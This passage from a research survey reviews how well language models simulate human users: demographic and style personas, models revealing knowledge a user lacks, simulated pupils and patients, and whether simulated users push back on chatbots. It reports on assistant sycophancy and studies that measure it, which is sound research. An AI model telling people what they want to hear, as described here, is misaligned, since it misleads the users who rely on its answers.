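When the researchers replaced the directives with randomly chosen WildChat profiles, the agent's average success fell by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks, compared with no persona. They see this as a realistic stress test, but some of the failures look artificial. In one, an instruction about style changed what the simulated customer communicated. The customer, who had a terse profile, asked the agent to cancel "the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four instead of two. A real customer who writes tersely still knows which two trips to cancel and has a strong reason to say so.

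### Naming a demographic group

Many persona prompts name only an age, a gender or a race, and include nothing about how the person writes. The most careful studies of such prompts are about judgments and survey answers, not conversation.

In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments with LLMs*, Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023) asked nine models to predict how a representative sample of Americans had rated Reddit comments for offensiveness and emails for politeness, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some prompts named the rater's group, with words such as "a Black person", and others did not. Naming the group reduced GPT-4's average error in predicting politeness scores by 0.107 points for Asian raters but increased it by 0.128 for Black raters. For Black raters' offensiveness scores, it reduced GPT-3.5's error by 0.177 and increased Mistral 7B's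 by 0.311. The GPT-3.5 result is doubtful, because the model gave no valid answer 71.1% of the time when the question mentioned a Black person.

When the prompt named no group, most models' predictions were closest to White raters' ratings. Part of that difference may be noise. Fewer Black and Asian people rated each text, so their average ratings vary more and are harder for any model to predict. Noise doesn't explain why naming the group so often failed to improve the predictions.

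Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, went back to the same ratings, plus some of how intimate tweets are, with 23 open models. They compared the whole spread of answers instead of averages, and calculated the gain from each description much as in the formula above. For offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, they also compared how far each group's average really lies from everyone's with how far naming the group moved the assistant-trained models:

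| Group | Real difference | Shift when the prompt names the group |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black raters and produced one for women that real raters did not show. On this task, the models' ratings were further from Black people's ratings when the prompt told them to answer as a Black person than when it described no one.

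Occhipinti and colleagues also tested 11 models before and after assistant training, a comparison that the studies of simulated customers lacked. Before the training, adding a demographic description improved predictions on average for every racial and gender group. Afterwards, it improved predictions for White people and men but made them worse for Black people, Asian people and women. Assistant training therefore seems to make models worse at using a demographic description, at least for ratings. It also made them better at rating overall, so switching to a model without assistant training would introduce other errors.

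### From ratings to speech

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) is the closest of these studies to speech. They recruited 3,200 people from 16 identity groups to answer open questions, some for their own group and others imitating a group they didn't belong to. Four models answered the same questions, with 100 answers per group from each source.

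When models were asked what it is like to live in America as a member of a group, their answers often resembled those of people imitating the group more than those of its members. Across four models and six measures of similarity, the answers were closer to the imitators' in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest that text that mentions an identity is often written about the group rather than by its members, so a label makes the model write what outsiders write about the group. In support of this, they found that the answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants when the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man".

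The models' answers also varied less than those of real people in the same group. When the researchers sorted 100 answers into five options, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only about three. Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers became as varied as people's. Assistant training is a more likely cause than the standard training objective, which Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame for rewarding the most probable text. In the ratings study, assistant training made the models concentrate their probability on one or two of the five answers. Blaming the objective seems wrong, or at least incomplete, because a model minimises it by giving rare answers their true probability.

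None of these results measure how much a demographic label distorts a request to an assistant. Choosing one of five ratings is a different task from writing a request, and a question about life as a blind person invites the model to talk about blindness in a way that a request to change a booking doesn't. On more constrained rating tasks, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found little misportrayal. The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to requests, and their directions probably don't either, since they vary between models even on the same emails.

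The tendency to treat a label as more informative than it is probably carries over to how models write. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to comment on a friend's social media post, it began with "Hey girl!" or "Hey sis" as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" as a White man. In τ-bench's retail tasks, speakers of AAVE and Standard American English wrote very similar messages, so an accurate simulator should change its wording very little between them. The risk is that a simulator will add a difference where there is none, as in the women's ratings. In realsim, a short description of a suitable person made the simulators wordier and led them to invent many more personal details.

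### Changing one thing changes the person

Those invented details matter even more when a developer compares two conditions. In *The Illusion of Intervention: Your LLM-Simulated Experiment is an Observational Study*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe two health coaches that talk to the same simulated user, a 30-year-old man. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general ones. A man in a technical conversation about exercise is probably an athlete, so a language model that continues the conversation plausibly gives the first coach a fitter client. If the second coach gets better ratings, it may be the better coach, or its client may be easier to please.

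In a randomised trial, the choice of coach can't change who the clients already are. Let L be what the prompt states about the user, X everything it leaves open, A the condition and Y the outcome:

Trial: Σₓ E[Y | A, x, L] · P(x | L)

Simulator: Σₓ E[Y | A, x, L] · P(x | A, L)

The simulator's population depends on A. Lin and colleagues vary what the user experiences, but the argument extends to a trait in the persona prompt. Suppose the dentist's clinic wants to know whether impatient people more often forget to mention the new day. It runs the simulator with "calm" in the persona and again with "impatient". These numbers are invented:

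| Stated trait | Mention the day, if used to chatbots | Mention the day, if new to chatbots | Share used to chatbots in the simulated population | Mention the day overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Impatient | 70% | 30% | 90% | 66% |

Impatience lowers the rate by 10 points among both experienced people and beginners. But the simulator shows a 6-point rise, because the word "impatient" also made most of the imagined people experienced. If half of them had been experienced in both runs, the rate would have fallen from 60% to 50%.

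If 90% of impatient people really are used to chatbots, 66% is the right forecast for them, and the clinic's only mistake is attributing the result to their impatience. If the association is the model's own stereotype, the forecast is wrong too. When a developer compares two versions of an assistant, the users are supposed to be the same, so a difference between them is a mistake even if it reflects a real association.

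To detect this drift, Lin and colleagues asked simulated users about things the condition couldn't have changed. In one experiment, the prompt gave only the user's age and sex, and a recommender either praised or criticized a book. The researchers then asked about the user's race, citizenship and politics, and whether the user already knew the book. In most models, the answers differed between the two conditions. Some difference would arise by chance, and a model may also make up a race only when asked. As the researchers added such details to the persona, identically in both conditions, the measured effect of the recommender's tone changed at first and then settled. This is better evidence of drift, because that pattern would be unlikely if the two populations had matched from the start.

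More detail didn't always help. In a survey version, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift in several models. Details related to the question, such as whether the person works in an industry that employs many immigrants, mostly reduced it. The clinic should therefore state how familiar the person is with chatbots before adding their job and home town.

### More like a user, or more like this user?

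A profile like those in RealUserSim could work by making the simulator resemble the person, or just by making it less like an assistant. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that distinguishes these two effects.

UserRepGen-4B is a small model trained to read a past conversation and describe the user's task and habits. During training, two other small models each acted out a description and compared the result with the original conversation, and UserRepGen learned to write a corrected description. Its output is still an ordinary description in words, but a more useful one. Instead of "goal-oriented", it might specify that the user adds requirements one at a time.

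GPT-5.4 mini then played the users and rated its own fidelity from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 4.95 with UserRepGen's descriptions and 3.90 with GPT-5.5's. The ratings agreed with the researchers' own preferences in 88 of 100 pairs, though the pairs excluded ties. Another weakness is that 200 of the 700 "original" conversations were simulated.

These descriptions, too, came from the conversation that the simulator had to reproduce. For a harder test, Mehri and colleagues used 147 people who each had two conversations. The simulator always got the task from the target conversation, but the description of habits came from a stranger, from the same person's other conversation, or from the target conversation itself. Even a stranger's habits raised fidelity well above what the task alone achieved. Habits from the same person's other conversation raised it only modestly further. So on a new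 task, the description mostly makes the simulator more realistic in general and adds only a little likeness to the individual.

Habits from the target conversation did much better. This may be because they hint at what the user is going to do, because people behave differently from one conversation to the next, or both. The descriptions do contain some information specific to the person. Using them, GPT-5.4 mini picked out another conversation by the same person from four candidates 51% of the time, against 25% by chance.

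Making a model sound more like a real user in general can make it less like the particular person described in the prompt. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), Jeong, Lee and colleagues found a direction in a model's internal activity that distinguishes a user's perspective from an assistant's. Pushing the model in that direction made its messages shorter and more casual. But in simulated maths tutoring, it exaggerated the behaviour the prompts asked for by 17.9 percentage points relative to real students, and it could override the differences between student profiles.

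### Where personas help

The prompt doesn't always need to describe a specific person. When Mehri and colleagues added habits to the task descriptions, their simulated users became more varied and more like the real population. With UserRepGen, the divergence between the simulated and real populations fell from 0.354 to 0.273 (identical populations would score zero).

Personas are also useful for finding an assistant's weak spots, where variety matters more than matching the real proportions of users. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson got the widest range of answers from most models with random everyday descriptions, such as having a cat named George, and never needed to specify race or gender. If the request must stay fixed, a developer can start from real messages. *PersonaFactory* (2026) rewrites logged requests in different voices and checks that the intent stays the same.

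A developer who tests an assistant with a terse persona can discover that it cancels the wrong bookings when a customer is vague. To find out how often that will happen, the developer still has to count how many real customers are that vague.

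## Can a model speak as someone who knows less than it does?

A developer can tell a simulator that the person it plays knows nothing about dentistry, but the model still has its knowledge of dentistry. A patient with an abscess who has never heard the word might write, "there's a lump on my gum and it hurts to chew". A simulator can work out the diagnosis from the symptoms and may ask about an abscess in its first message, so the clinic's assistant never has to work out what is wrong. Psychologists call the human version of this problem the curse of knowledge, meaning that people who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it.

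### A hundred people with the same question

Search queries offer the cleanest test because they are short and written before anyone has replied. In *UQV100*, Bailey, Moffat and colleagues (2016) wrote backstories for 100 search topics and paid crowd workers to read them. In one, someone has long dreamed of a fishing holiday in Maryland, thinks they may need a licence and wonders how to get one. After reading a backstory, workers typed the first query they would enter into a search engine. The 263 workers contributed 10,835 queries, about 108 per backstory.

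This is a real version of the dentist's hundred patients. Everyone has the same intent, which the researchers fixed before anyone typed, and no assistant has influenced the wording. For the fishing licence, there were still 53 different queries after Bailey and colleagues corrected the workers' spelling. Fourteen people typed the most popular one, "maryland fishing license", and 40 of the 53 came from one person each. A simulator that always wrote the most popular query would match only about one person in eight.

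Like the paid customers in τ-bench, the workers were playing a part and could borrow words from the backstory. Bailey and colleagues used pronouns ("How do you get one?") to avoid suggesting an obvious query, but the backstory still contains "Maryland", "fishing" and "license". Queries from people with their own reasons for searching may vary even more.

In *Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?*, Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the same backstories, along with one example of a backstory and its human queries. Without the example, the model wrote long questions. The model reproduced at least 10.3% of the workers' different queries exactly, and at most 18.7% when punctuation, word endings, small words and word order were ignored. A second group of workers would also have missed many of the first group's queries, since many were each written by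 only one worker, but Alaofi and colleagues didn't calculate how much two groups of people would overlap.

The search results were more alike than the queries. Of the relevant pages that either set of queries found in the top 100 results, both sets found up to 71.1%. This overlap is encouraging for researchers who only need queries to collect pages for assessment. It is weaker evidence about whether the model searches as people do, because a search engine can return the same page for quite different wordings. The workers' queries brought up nearly twice as many different pages in the top ten results. There were more of these queries, but the number of different pages also grew faster with each query added.

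Zendel and colleagues later found that models varied the grammar of their queries more than people did, but that the two sets of queries led to different results when researchers used them to evaluate search engines. They concluded that models could not yet replace human searchers in such research, according to the summary in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026). Neither comparison separated unusual wording from wording the searcher had no way of knowing, which Ma and colleagues set out to do.

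### Words the searcher hasn't learned yet

Ma and colleagues had eight models write 77,004 queries for UQV100's topics, then traced where each concept in a query could have come from. A concept here is a word or short phrase. In one backstory, a friend is worried about their health after visiting Britain during the mad cow disease outbreak, and the searcher wants to know the symptoms in humans. Each concept goes into the first of these zones that fits:

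- Backstory: the concept appears in the backstory, as "mad cow disease" does.
- Human-central: at least 10% of the workers used it.
- Human-tail: some workers used it, but fewer than 10%. Under 2% wrote "affect", for example.
- Answer-side: no worker used it, but it is among the 200 most distinctive terms in the pages that answer the question, and at least two of those pages contain it.

Generic words such as "guidance" don't count, and a few concepts fit none of the zones. One model's query was "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob". Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease is the human form of mad cow disease. A person might well learn that name from the first page they open and use it in their second search, but the model used it in its first.

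Answer-side concepts made up 7.40% of the non-generic concepts in the models' queries, and they turned up in 97 of the 100 topics. But the 7.40% includes two sets of prompts that deliberately gave the models extracts or key terms from the relevant pages, to check that the method would detect them. The other three sets, which contained only the backstory and instructions, are a better guide to ordinary simulation:

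| Instructions | Answer-side share of concepts | Queries with at least one answer-side concept |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of knowledge | 6.84% | 33.5% |
| Write as an expert in the subject | 5.60% | 41.5% |
| Avoid concepts the backstory doesn't support | 6.28% | 20.7% |

The expert prompt has the lowest share of answer-side concepts but the most queries containing one, because its queries were longer, at 17.9 words or pieces of words against 12.2 for the plain prompt. One answer-side concept is 20% of a query with five concepts but only 10% of a query with ten. The last column is more useful for judging how often a simulated searcher reveals knowledge it shouldn't have.

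Three people then checked 220 of the flagged concepts, judging whether an ordinary searcher would know them. They decided that 45.5% would require research and another 22.7% would require personal experience, which together give the 68.2% precision that Ma and colleagues report. Most of the rest were common knowledge, and some were in the backstory in slightly different words. The stricter figure of 45.5% fell short of the 50% threshold that Ma and colleagues had set beforehand, so they treat the label as a warning sign rather than proof. If the same proportion holds for the plain prompt, an ordinary searcher would have to look up about 3% of the concepts in its queries.

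The method also can't show that models do this more than people. A concept counts as answer-side only if no worker used it, so the workers' own rate is zero by definition. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and make no such comparison. New workers would surely use some answer-side concepts too, since many of the original workers typed something that nobody else did. To measure this, researchers could define the zones from half of the workers and count the answer-side concepts in the other half's queries.

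Wordiness may also explain some of the problem. The workers' queries averaged about five words, less than half the length of those from the plain prompt. A longer query has more room for a concept that no worker mentioned, regardless of what the model knows.

### Telling a model what not to know

Instructions to avoid unsupported concepts, with an example, lowered the share of affected queries from a third to a fifth. Switching to another model made little difference. When Ma and colleagues compared average rates across topics, prompts and models, the topic accounted for about 67% of the variation, since some questions have more technical answers than others. The prompt and the model each accounted for less than 1%.

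Instructions probably fail partly because models are poor judges of what people know. Six models classified the same concepts that the human annotators did, and they mistook between 16% and 32% of the concepts that required research for common knowledge. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models reached 0.79 with one another but about 0.36 with the annotators, so asking several models instead of one wouldn't correct the error.

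This is a reason to doubt the high scores GPT-4o gave simulated users in RealUserSim for matching real users' knowledge. A model that overestimates what people know may fail to detect when a simulated user knows too much.

Models do much better when told which concepts to leave out. Ma and colleagues listed these concepts for each of 40 topics, and 94.9% of the queries models wrote with these lists contained no concepts from the answer. So the models can avoid the concepts they are given, but they have trouble working out which ones a person wouldn't know.

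Filtering the queries afterwards worked even better. For each topic, Ma and colleagues pooled several hundred queries from the three ordinary prompts and selected those with the fewest answer-side concepts. This removed the problem in 99 of the 100 topics, and a pool of five queries was enough for 95% of them. However, about two thirds of the plain prompt's queries already had no answer-side concepts, so a search through hundreds would very likely find a clean one. The filter also selected queries using the same labels that were used to score them.

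In practice, the labels require about a hundred human queries for each topic, and a developer who has those hardly needs simulated ones. Ma and colleagues also point out that the queries left after selection are still less varied than people's. The technique therefore seems more useful for checking a simulator than for running one.

In evaluations of search engines, the leaked knowledge explained only about 1% of the variation in a standard measure of search quality, beyond what the prompt and the query's length explained. Deleting the answer-side words from a query lowered its score more than deleting other words at random, so these words did affect individual searches, but only about a third of the queries contained any.

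Such words could affect a conversation more, because if the dentist's patient names the abscess, the assistant has no reason to ask where the pain is.

### Getting the answer wrong

Someone who knows less also makes mistakes, and schools have better records of mistakes than search engines do. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used 71,789 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils, mostly aged 8 to 11, gave to questions about short texts. They split the classes into two halves, using one to compare with the simulators and the other to show how much real groups differ.

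Six models then answered the questions as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader, after being reminded that the pupil might sometimes be wrong. The pupils in the comparison half averaged 68.7% correct, while the models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. The real pupils' scores varied widely, but hardly any of the simulated pupils did badly. Random guessing averaged 37.8%, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was.

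The models may have scored near-perfectly without ignoring the role, because the prompt asked what a typical pupil would answer. If most pupils get nearly every question right, a model that always gives the typical answer will too. This would be the same mistake as typing "maryland fishing license" every time. Asking the models what share of pupils would get each question right would help show whether they misjudge children or just always choose the most likely answer.

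Balog and Bakken's remedy is to take information away from the model. They base it on working memory, the small store in which a reader holds facts while using them. The model reads the text and writes down a few facts from it, then answers the question from those facts alone. In the version that imitates reading the text once, the model keeps at most four facts and doesn't see the question beforehand. In the version that imitates scanning for an answer, it sees the question first and keeps at most two.

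| | Gap from pupils' average score | Distance from pupils' spread of scores | Correlation with how hard pupils found each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other half of the pupils | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.895 |
| Random guessing | 0.309 | 0.518 | 0.409 |
| Prompt only, six models | 0.269–0.298 | 0.634–0.773 | 0.241–0.326 |
| Reading once, four facts | 0.031–0.129 | 0.086–0.188 | 0.224–0.377 |
| Scanning, two facts | 0.226–0.281 | 0.418–0.668 | 0.285–0.455 |

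The third column uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. By this measure and the average score, the single-reading version is a large improvement. But it doesn't get the same questions wrong as pupils do. Its correlation with real difficulty is well below that of the other pupils, and even below that of random guessing. Guessing probably does fairly well here because questions with more possible answers are harder for everyone. A teacher who used these simulated pupils would learn very little about which questions are too hard.

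In one variation, Balog and Bakken dropped facts at random instead of letting the model choose the most important ones, and the results were about as good. So the improvement comes from having less information, not from imitating how a child chooses what to remember, and Balog and Bakken claim no more than that. Cruder methods did worse. Flipping correct answers at random produced the right average but almost no correlation with difficulty, and an instruction to act as a below-average pupil had little effect on one of the two models.

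All of this is only indirect evidence about speech. Balog and Bakken left out the questions that pupils answered in their own words, so the simulated pupils only chose from given options. A model could choose the wrong option as often as a child does and still explain its choice in an adult's vocabulary. The method also removes only facts about one text and leaves the rest of the model's knowledge intact, so it can simulate a child who has forgotten what the text says about volcanoes, but not one who has never come across the word "magma".

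### Users who learn during the conversation

Conversations add a further difficulty because people may learn during them. In *KNOWSIM*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that tracks what its simulated user has learned. For each question, a language model lists the concepts a person needs to understand the answer, and which of them depend on others. The simulated user's grasp of each concept has one of four levels: unaware, struggling, partial or good. A novice starts with a good grasp of far fewer concepts than an advanced user.

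After each reply from the assistant, a program updates the record. A thorough explanation raises a concept by one level if the user has grasped the concepts it depends on. Mentioning a concept can make the user aware of it but takes them no further. If a reply contains too much that is new, the user absorbs less of everything. The user never forgets anything during a conversation, which presumably overstates how much real learners retain.

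A language model then writes the next message from this record. It must not mention concepts the user is unaware of, and it should make mistakes about those the user is struggling with. The model is still told to hide knowledge, but the record lists which knowledge to hide, and such lists were what worked for search queries.

Lee and colleagues tested the simulator against 705 sessions in which people learned from an AI assistant. Some worked on competition maths and others on questions from professional fields. The assistants differed in their teaching strategy or in the model behind them. Whenever people's results or ratings clearly favoured one assistant over another, Lee and colleagues checked whether the simulator favoured the same one:

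| | All users | Novices | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27 of 37 | 13 of 13 | 14 of 24 |
| Professional questions | 26 of 35 | 10 of 12 | 16 of 23 |

The overall agreement of 73% and 74% is better than the 50% expected by chance, but the comparisons overlap because the same two assistants can be compared up to four times, once each on knowledge gained, overload, how well the explanations suited the user, and overall quality. The simulator did best with novices. Lee and colleagues suggest that novices mainly judge an assistant by whether they can follow it, while people who know more also care about things the simulator leaves out.

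It is less clear whether the benefit comes from tracking the user's learning. Only the overall quality ratings allow a comparison with ordinary prompted simulators, and that comparison uses only 22 pairs of assistants. KnowSim agreed with people on 17 of the pairs (77%), and a prompted simulator with a profile and a fixed level of knowledge agreed on 16 (73%).

The conversations give slightly better evidence. In maths, real users averaged 8.6 exchanges and KnowSim's users 9.1, while users simulated with the simplest prompt averaged only 3.1 because they soon said they were satisfied. The concepts KnowSim's users engaged with also overlapped more with those of real users. But on the professional questions, KnowSim's conversations were too long, averaging 7.3 exchanges when real users averaged 5.4, and the simplest prompt came closest with 5.7. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether the simulated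 novices worded their questions as real novices do.

### What patients leave out

Lay people who ask for medical advice can describe their symptoms in everyday words, but they may not know which ones matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. In autumn 2024, most participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ about what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind. A control group used whatever they would normally use, mostly a search engine or a health website.

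*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* also reports a simulated version of the experiment, in which a language model received the scenario and played the patient. The simulated patient consulted the same three assistants in 300 conversations.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
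| Simulated patient consulting an assistant | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participant consulting an assistant | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

A hospital that tested these assistants on simulated patients would have expected real people to do much better than they did. Like real people, the simulated patients named a relevant condition far less often than the assistants could when given the whole scenario. But the simulated patients chose a course of action as well as the assistants did when given the whole scenario directly.

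Bean and colleagues read 30 of the human conversations. In 16 of them, the first message left out information that the assistant needed, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. The participants had all the details in writing, so they knew about the symptoms. Some may have been careless, but a person who doesn't know what a sudden headache can mean also has no reason to stress that it was sudden.

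People also missed information in the assistants' replies. The assistants mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, but only about a third of participants then named one. They had to choose from an average of 2.21 suggestions, most of them wrong. A simulated patient with a model's medical knowledge has an advantage at both stages, since it can recognise which symptoms to report and which suggestion is right. The experiment didn't separate these two advantages, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from what the simulated patients wrote.

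The simulated patients were also too consistent. Bean and colleagues ran each of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant ten times, and in 26 of them the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never. Their results had some relation to those of real people. For GPT-4o, the regression coefficient was 0.33, meaning people did about 33 percentage points better on a scenario where simulated patients always succeeded than on one where they always failed. But for naming conditions, the coefficients were close to zero or negative with all three assistants. With only ten scenarios, these estimates are very uncertain and don't rule out a modest relationship.

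### Playing the expert

There is much less evidence on simulated experts. Ma and colleagues' expert prompt made the queries almost 50% longer and more likely to contain concepts from the answer, but a real expert might know those concepts before searching. The study had no separate set of experts' queries for comparison.

*MentalHospital* (2026), a virtual environment for psychiatric consultations, comes closer to comparing models with real experts. It had 12 language models, 8 human experts and 14 medical trainees each act as the clinician. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the experts were on average 37 percentage points ahead of the strongest medical model, and the trainees were 27 points ahead. So in some fields models can know less than an expert while still knowing more than a lay person.

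The clinicians also talked to patients differently from the models. They scored higher than the best models for interviewing (4.25 against 3.72) because they gathered information more efficiently, but much lower for expressed empathy (1.22 against 2.16). A simulated psychiatrist that talks as these models do would therefore express more sympathy than a real one and gather information less efficiently. This resembles the excess politeness of simulated customers. However, the models' task was to be good clinicians, not to imitate how clinicians talk, and a prompt that asked for imitation might bring them closer.

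## Do simulated speakers react to the assistant as real people do?

A person's first message depends on what they want and how they write, and later messages also depend on what the assistant has just done. A simulator can therefore word its messages well and still fail by replying in much the same way whether the assistant helped, misunderstood or refused. This failure doesn't show in first messages, because the user has nothing to react to yet.

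Suppose an assistant disagrees with half of its users about something they said and agrees with the other half. The table shows invented numbers for how often people and two simulators push back.

| | Assistant disagrees | Assistant agrees | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20% | 8% | 14% | 12 points |
| Simulator A | 14% | 14% | 14% | 0 points |
| Simulator B | 40% | 28% | 34% | 12 points |

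Simulator A has level fidelity, meaning that it pushes back as often as people do overall, but it has no effect fidelity, because its behaviour doesn't change with the assistant's. Simulator B pushes back far too often, but the rate changes by the right amount when the assistant's behaviour changes. A developer could use simulator A to estimate how often users will argue. To choose between a blunt assistant and a flattering one, they would need simulator B, because simulator A would show no difference between the two.

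### Pushing back when the assistant disagrees

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, searched WildChat for replies in which the chatbot clearly challenged or endorsed a view the user had presented as their own. For 1,777 such replies, simulators received the conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message, or indicated that the user would not answer. A language model then labelled the real and simulated messages without being given their source. It counted a message as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the chatbot had said, or insisted on their own position.

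Let Δ be the rate of pushback after a challenge minus the rate after an endorsement. The stance gap compares the simulator's Δ with that of real users:

D = Δ(simulator) − Δ(real users)

A simulator that always pushes back 20 percentage points more often than people do has a D of zero, because the excess cancels out. A negative D means the simulator changes its behaviour less than people do.

When real users replied, they pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of each, so D was −0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to −0.08).

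However, Luna did react to challenges in another way. In 21.2% of its messages after a challenge, it told the chatbot that it had misread the request ("I meant ..."), compared with 3.5% after an endorsement. Real users did this in only 5.7% and 2.8% of their messages. Huang doesn't count these restatements as pushback, but a language model read 40 of Luna's and found that 19 of them just insisted on the same request in other words. If a share f of all restatements is really pushback, the stance gap becomes

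D = 0.148 f − 0.122

If 30% to 50% of restatements count, D is between −0.08 and −0.05. If all of them count, D is +0.03, which is not clearly different from zero. Luna often responds to disagreement by claiming that the chatbot misunderstood, which real people seldom do, so it would be wrong to conclude that Luna ignores disagreement.

### Checking facts instead of defending a view

Luna's pushback depended much more on whether the chatbot was right. For each challenge, a language model judged whether the chatbot's objection was correct, and for each endorsement, whether the view it endorsed was correct:

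| Chatbot's reply | Chatbot's position | Real users push back | Luna pushes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge | Incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement | Correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement | Incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

When the chatbot was right, Luna pushed back a little more after challenges than after endorsements, as people do, but when the chatbot was wrong, Luna pushed back more after endorsements. These differences happened to cancel out, so the overall rates were identical. A collection with more or fewer mistaken claims would have given a different D.

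In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, because the fall takes forever and the hole evaporates first. The chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, objected that the infinite time was only an artefact of the coordinates, and so argued against the claim it was supposed to hold. A language model read 20 conversations in which Luna disputed the chatbot's agreement with the user, and found that Luna corrected the user's own claim in 10 of them, while none of the real users did.

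This looks like the curse of knowledge again, in reactions rather than search queries. The pattern is more robust than the main result because it persists when restatements count as pushback. But the model that judged correctness belongs to the same GPT family as Luna, so its judgments partly reflect what both models have learned. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged a sample of the challenges instead, Luna's rates changed little (25.4% and 49.5%), but real users also pushed back more often when the chatbot was wrong (26.6% against 13.8%).

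Developers use simulated users like these to test for sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A good test needs users who insist on something false, to see whether the assistant gives in. Luna would mostly apply pressure when the assistant is wrong and so should give in.

Huang tried two ways to make Luna react more like a person. The first was to show it how three real users had replied in similar conversations where the chatbot took the same stance. This brought the amount of pushback closer to the real level, at about 24%, but so did three replies picked at random. Neither set of examples made Luna push back noticeably more after challenges than after endorsements.

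The second was to tell Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the chatbot agreed. On 360 conversations, pushback then differed by 12 points between challenges and endorsements, close to the 10 points for real users. Most of the improvement came from Luna attacking its own position less often. Pushback after endorsements of incorrect views fell from 56.6% to 41.3%, while pushback after incorrect challenges hardly changed, from 53.7% to 52.0%. Luna may have followed only the part of the instruction about agreement, so the result doesn't show that the prompt limited the knowledge it used.

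### How far to trust the stance gap

Huang did not assign challenges and endorsements at random but found them with different search procedures, and the two sets differ in topic and date. In the largest batch collected with a single procedure, D was −0.08, with an interval that just reaches zero. The result also depends on the judge. On samples of 100 conversations, D was also negative with Claude Opus 5.5 as judge, but it was +0.02 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

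The search also selected unusually blatant challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, real users pushed back only 8% to 10% of the time, about as often as after an endorsement in the main data. The sample is very small, but it suggests that people often don't push back on milder disagreement. If so, a simulator that doesn't react to mild disagreement may be fairly realistic.

Four other models played the same users, the Claude models in only about 200 of the conversations:

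| | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 points |

Sonnet and Opus resemble simulator B. They respond to disagreement at least as strongly as people do, but push back more than twice as often. Haiku's rate of pushback is closest to that of real users, but the sample is too small to tell whether its sensitivity to disagreement is closer to theirs or to Luna's.

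Every model except Haiku argued more than people did, but Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers in τ-bench tend to keep cooperating when the agent makes errors. Simulated users are therefore too agreeable only in some settings. A language model can check a claim about black holes, but someone returning shoes rarely says anything the model could identify as false.

The same simulator can react to the assistant as real people do in one behaviour but not in another. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four assistants, and GPT-4o played each of those people with the same four assistants. Another model scored every turn from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, which for a user means excessive praise or agreement. The simulated users averaged 3.41 and the real users 1.18. But when an assistant became more sycophantic, both groups became more sycophantic in their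 next message by the same small amount (a coefficient of 0.057 for both).

That match may be partly luck, since 90% of real users had the lowest possible score and so had little room to vary. The simulated users did not match real users in their attempts to build a personal relationship. Real users made more of these attempts after the assistant made them, while simulated users consistently made many, whatever the assistant did.

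### A good shopping assistant and a bad one

Randomly assigning people to different assistants is a cleaner way to measure their reactions. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) did this with 897 paid participants, who held 4,146 conversations about buying clothes and shoes to their own taste. Four in five conversations were with a helpful assistant. The rest were with one that had a worse search engine and instructions to misread requests slightly, dwell on unimportant details and bring up fun facts. When a customer asked for black heels for a wedding, it wondered whether they would dance all night and mentioned brides who wear black shoes as a sign of commitment until death.

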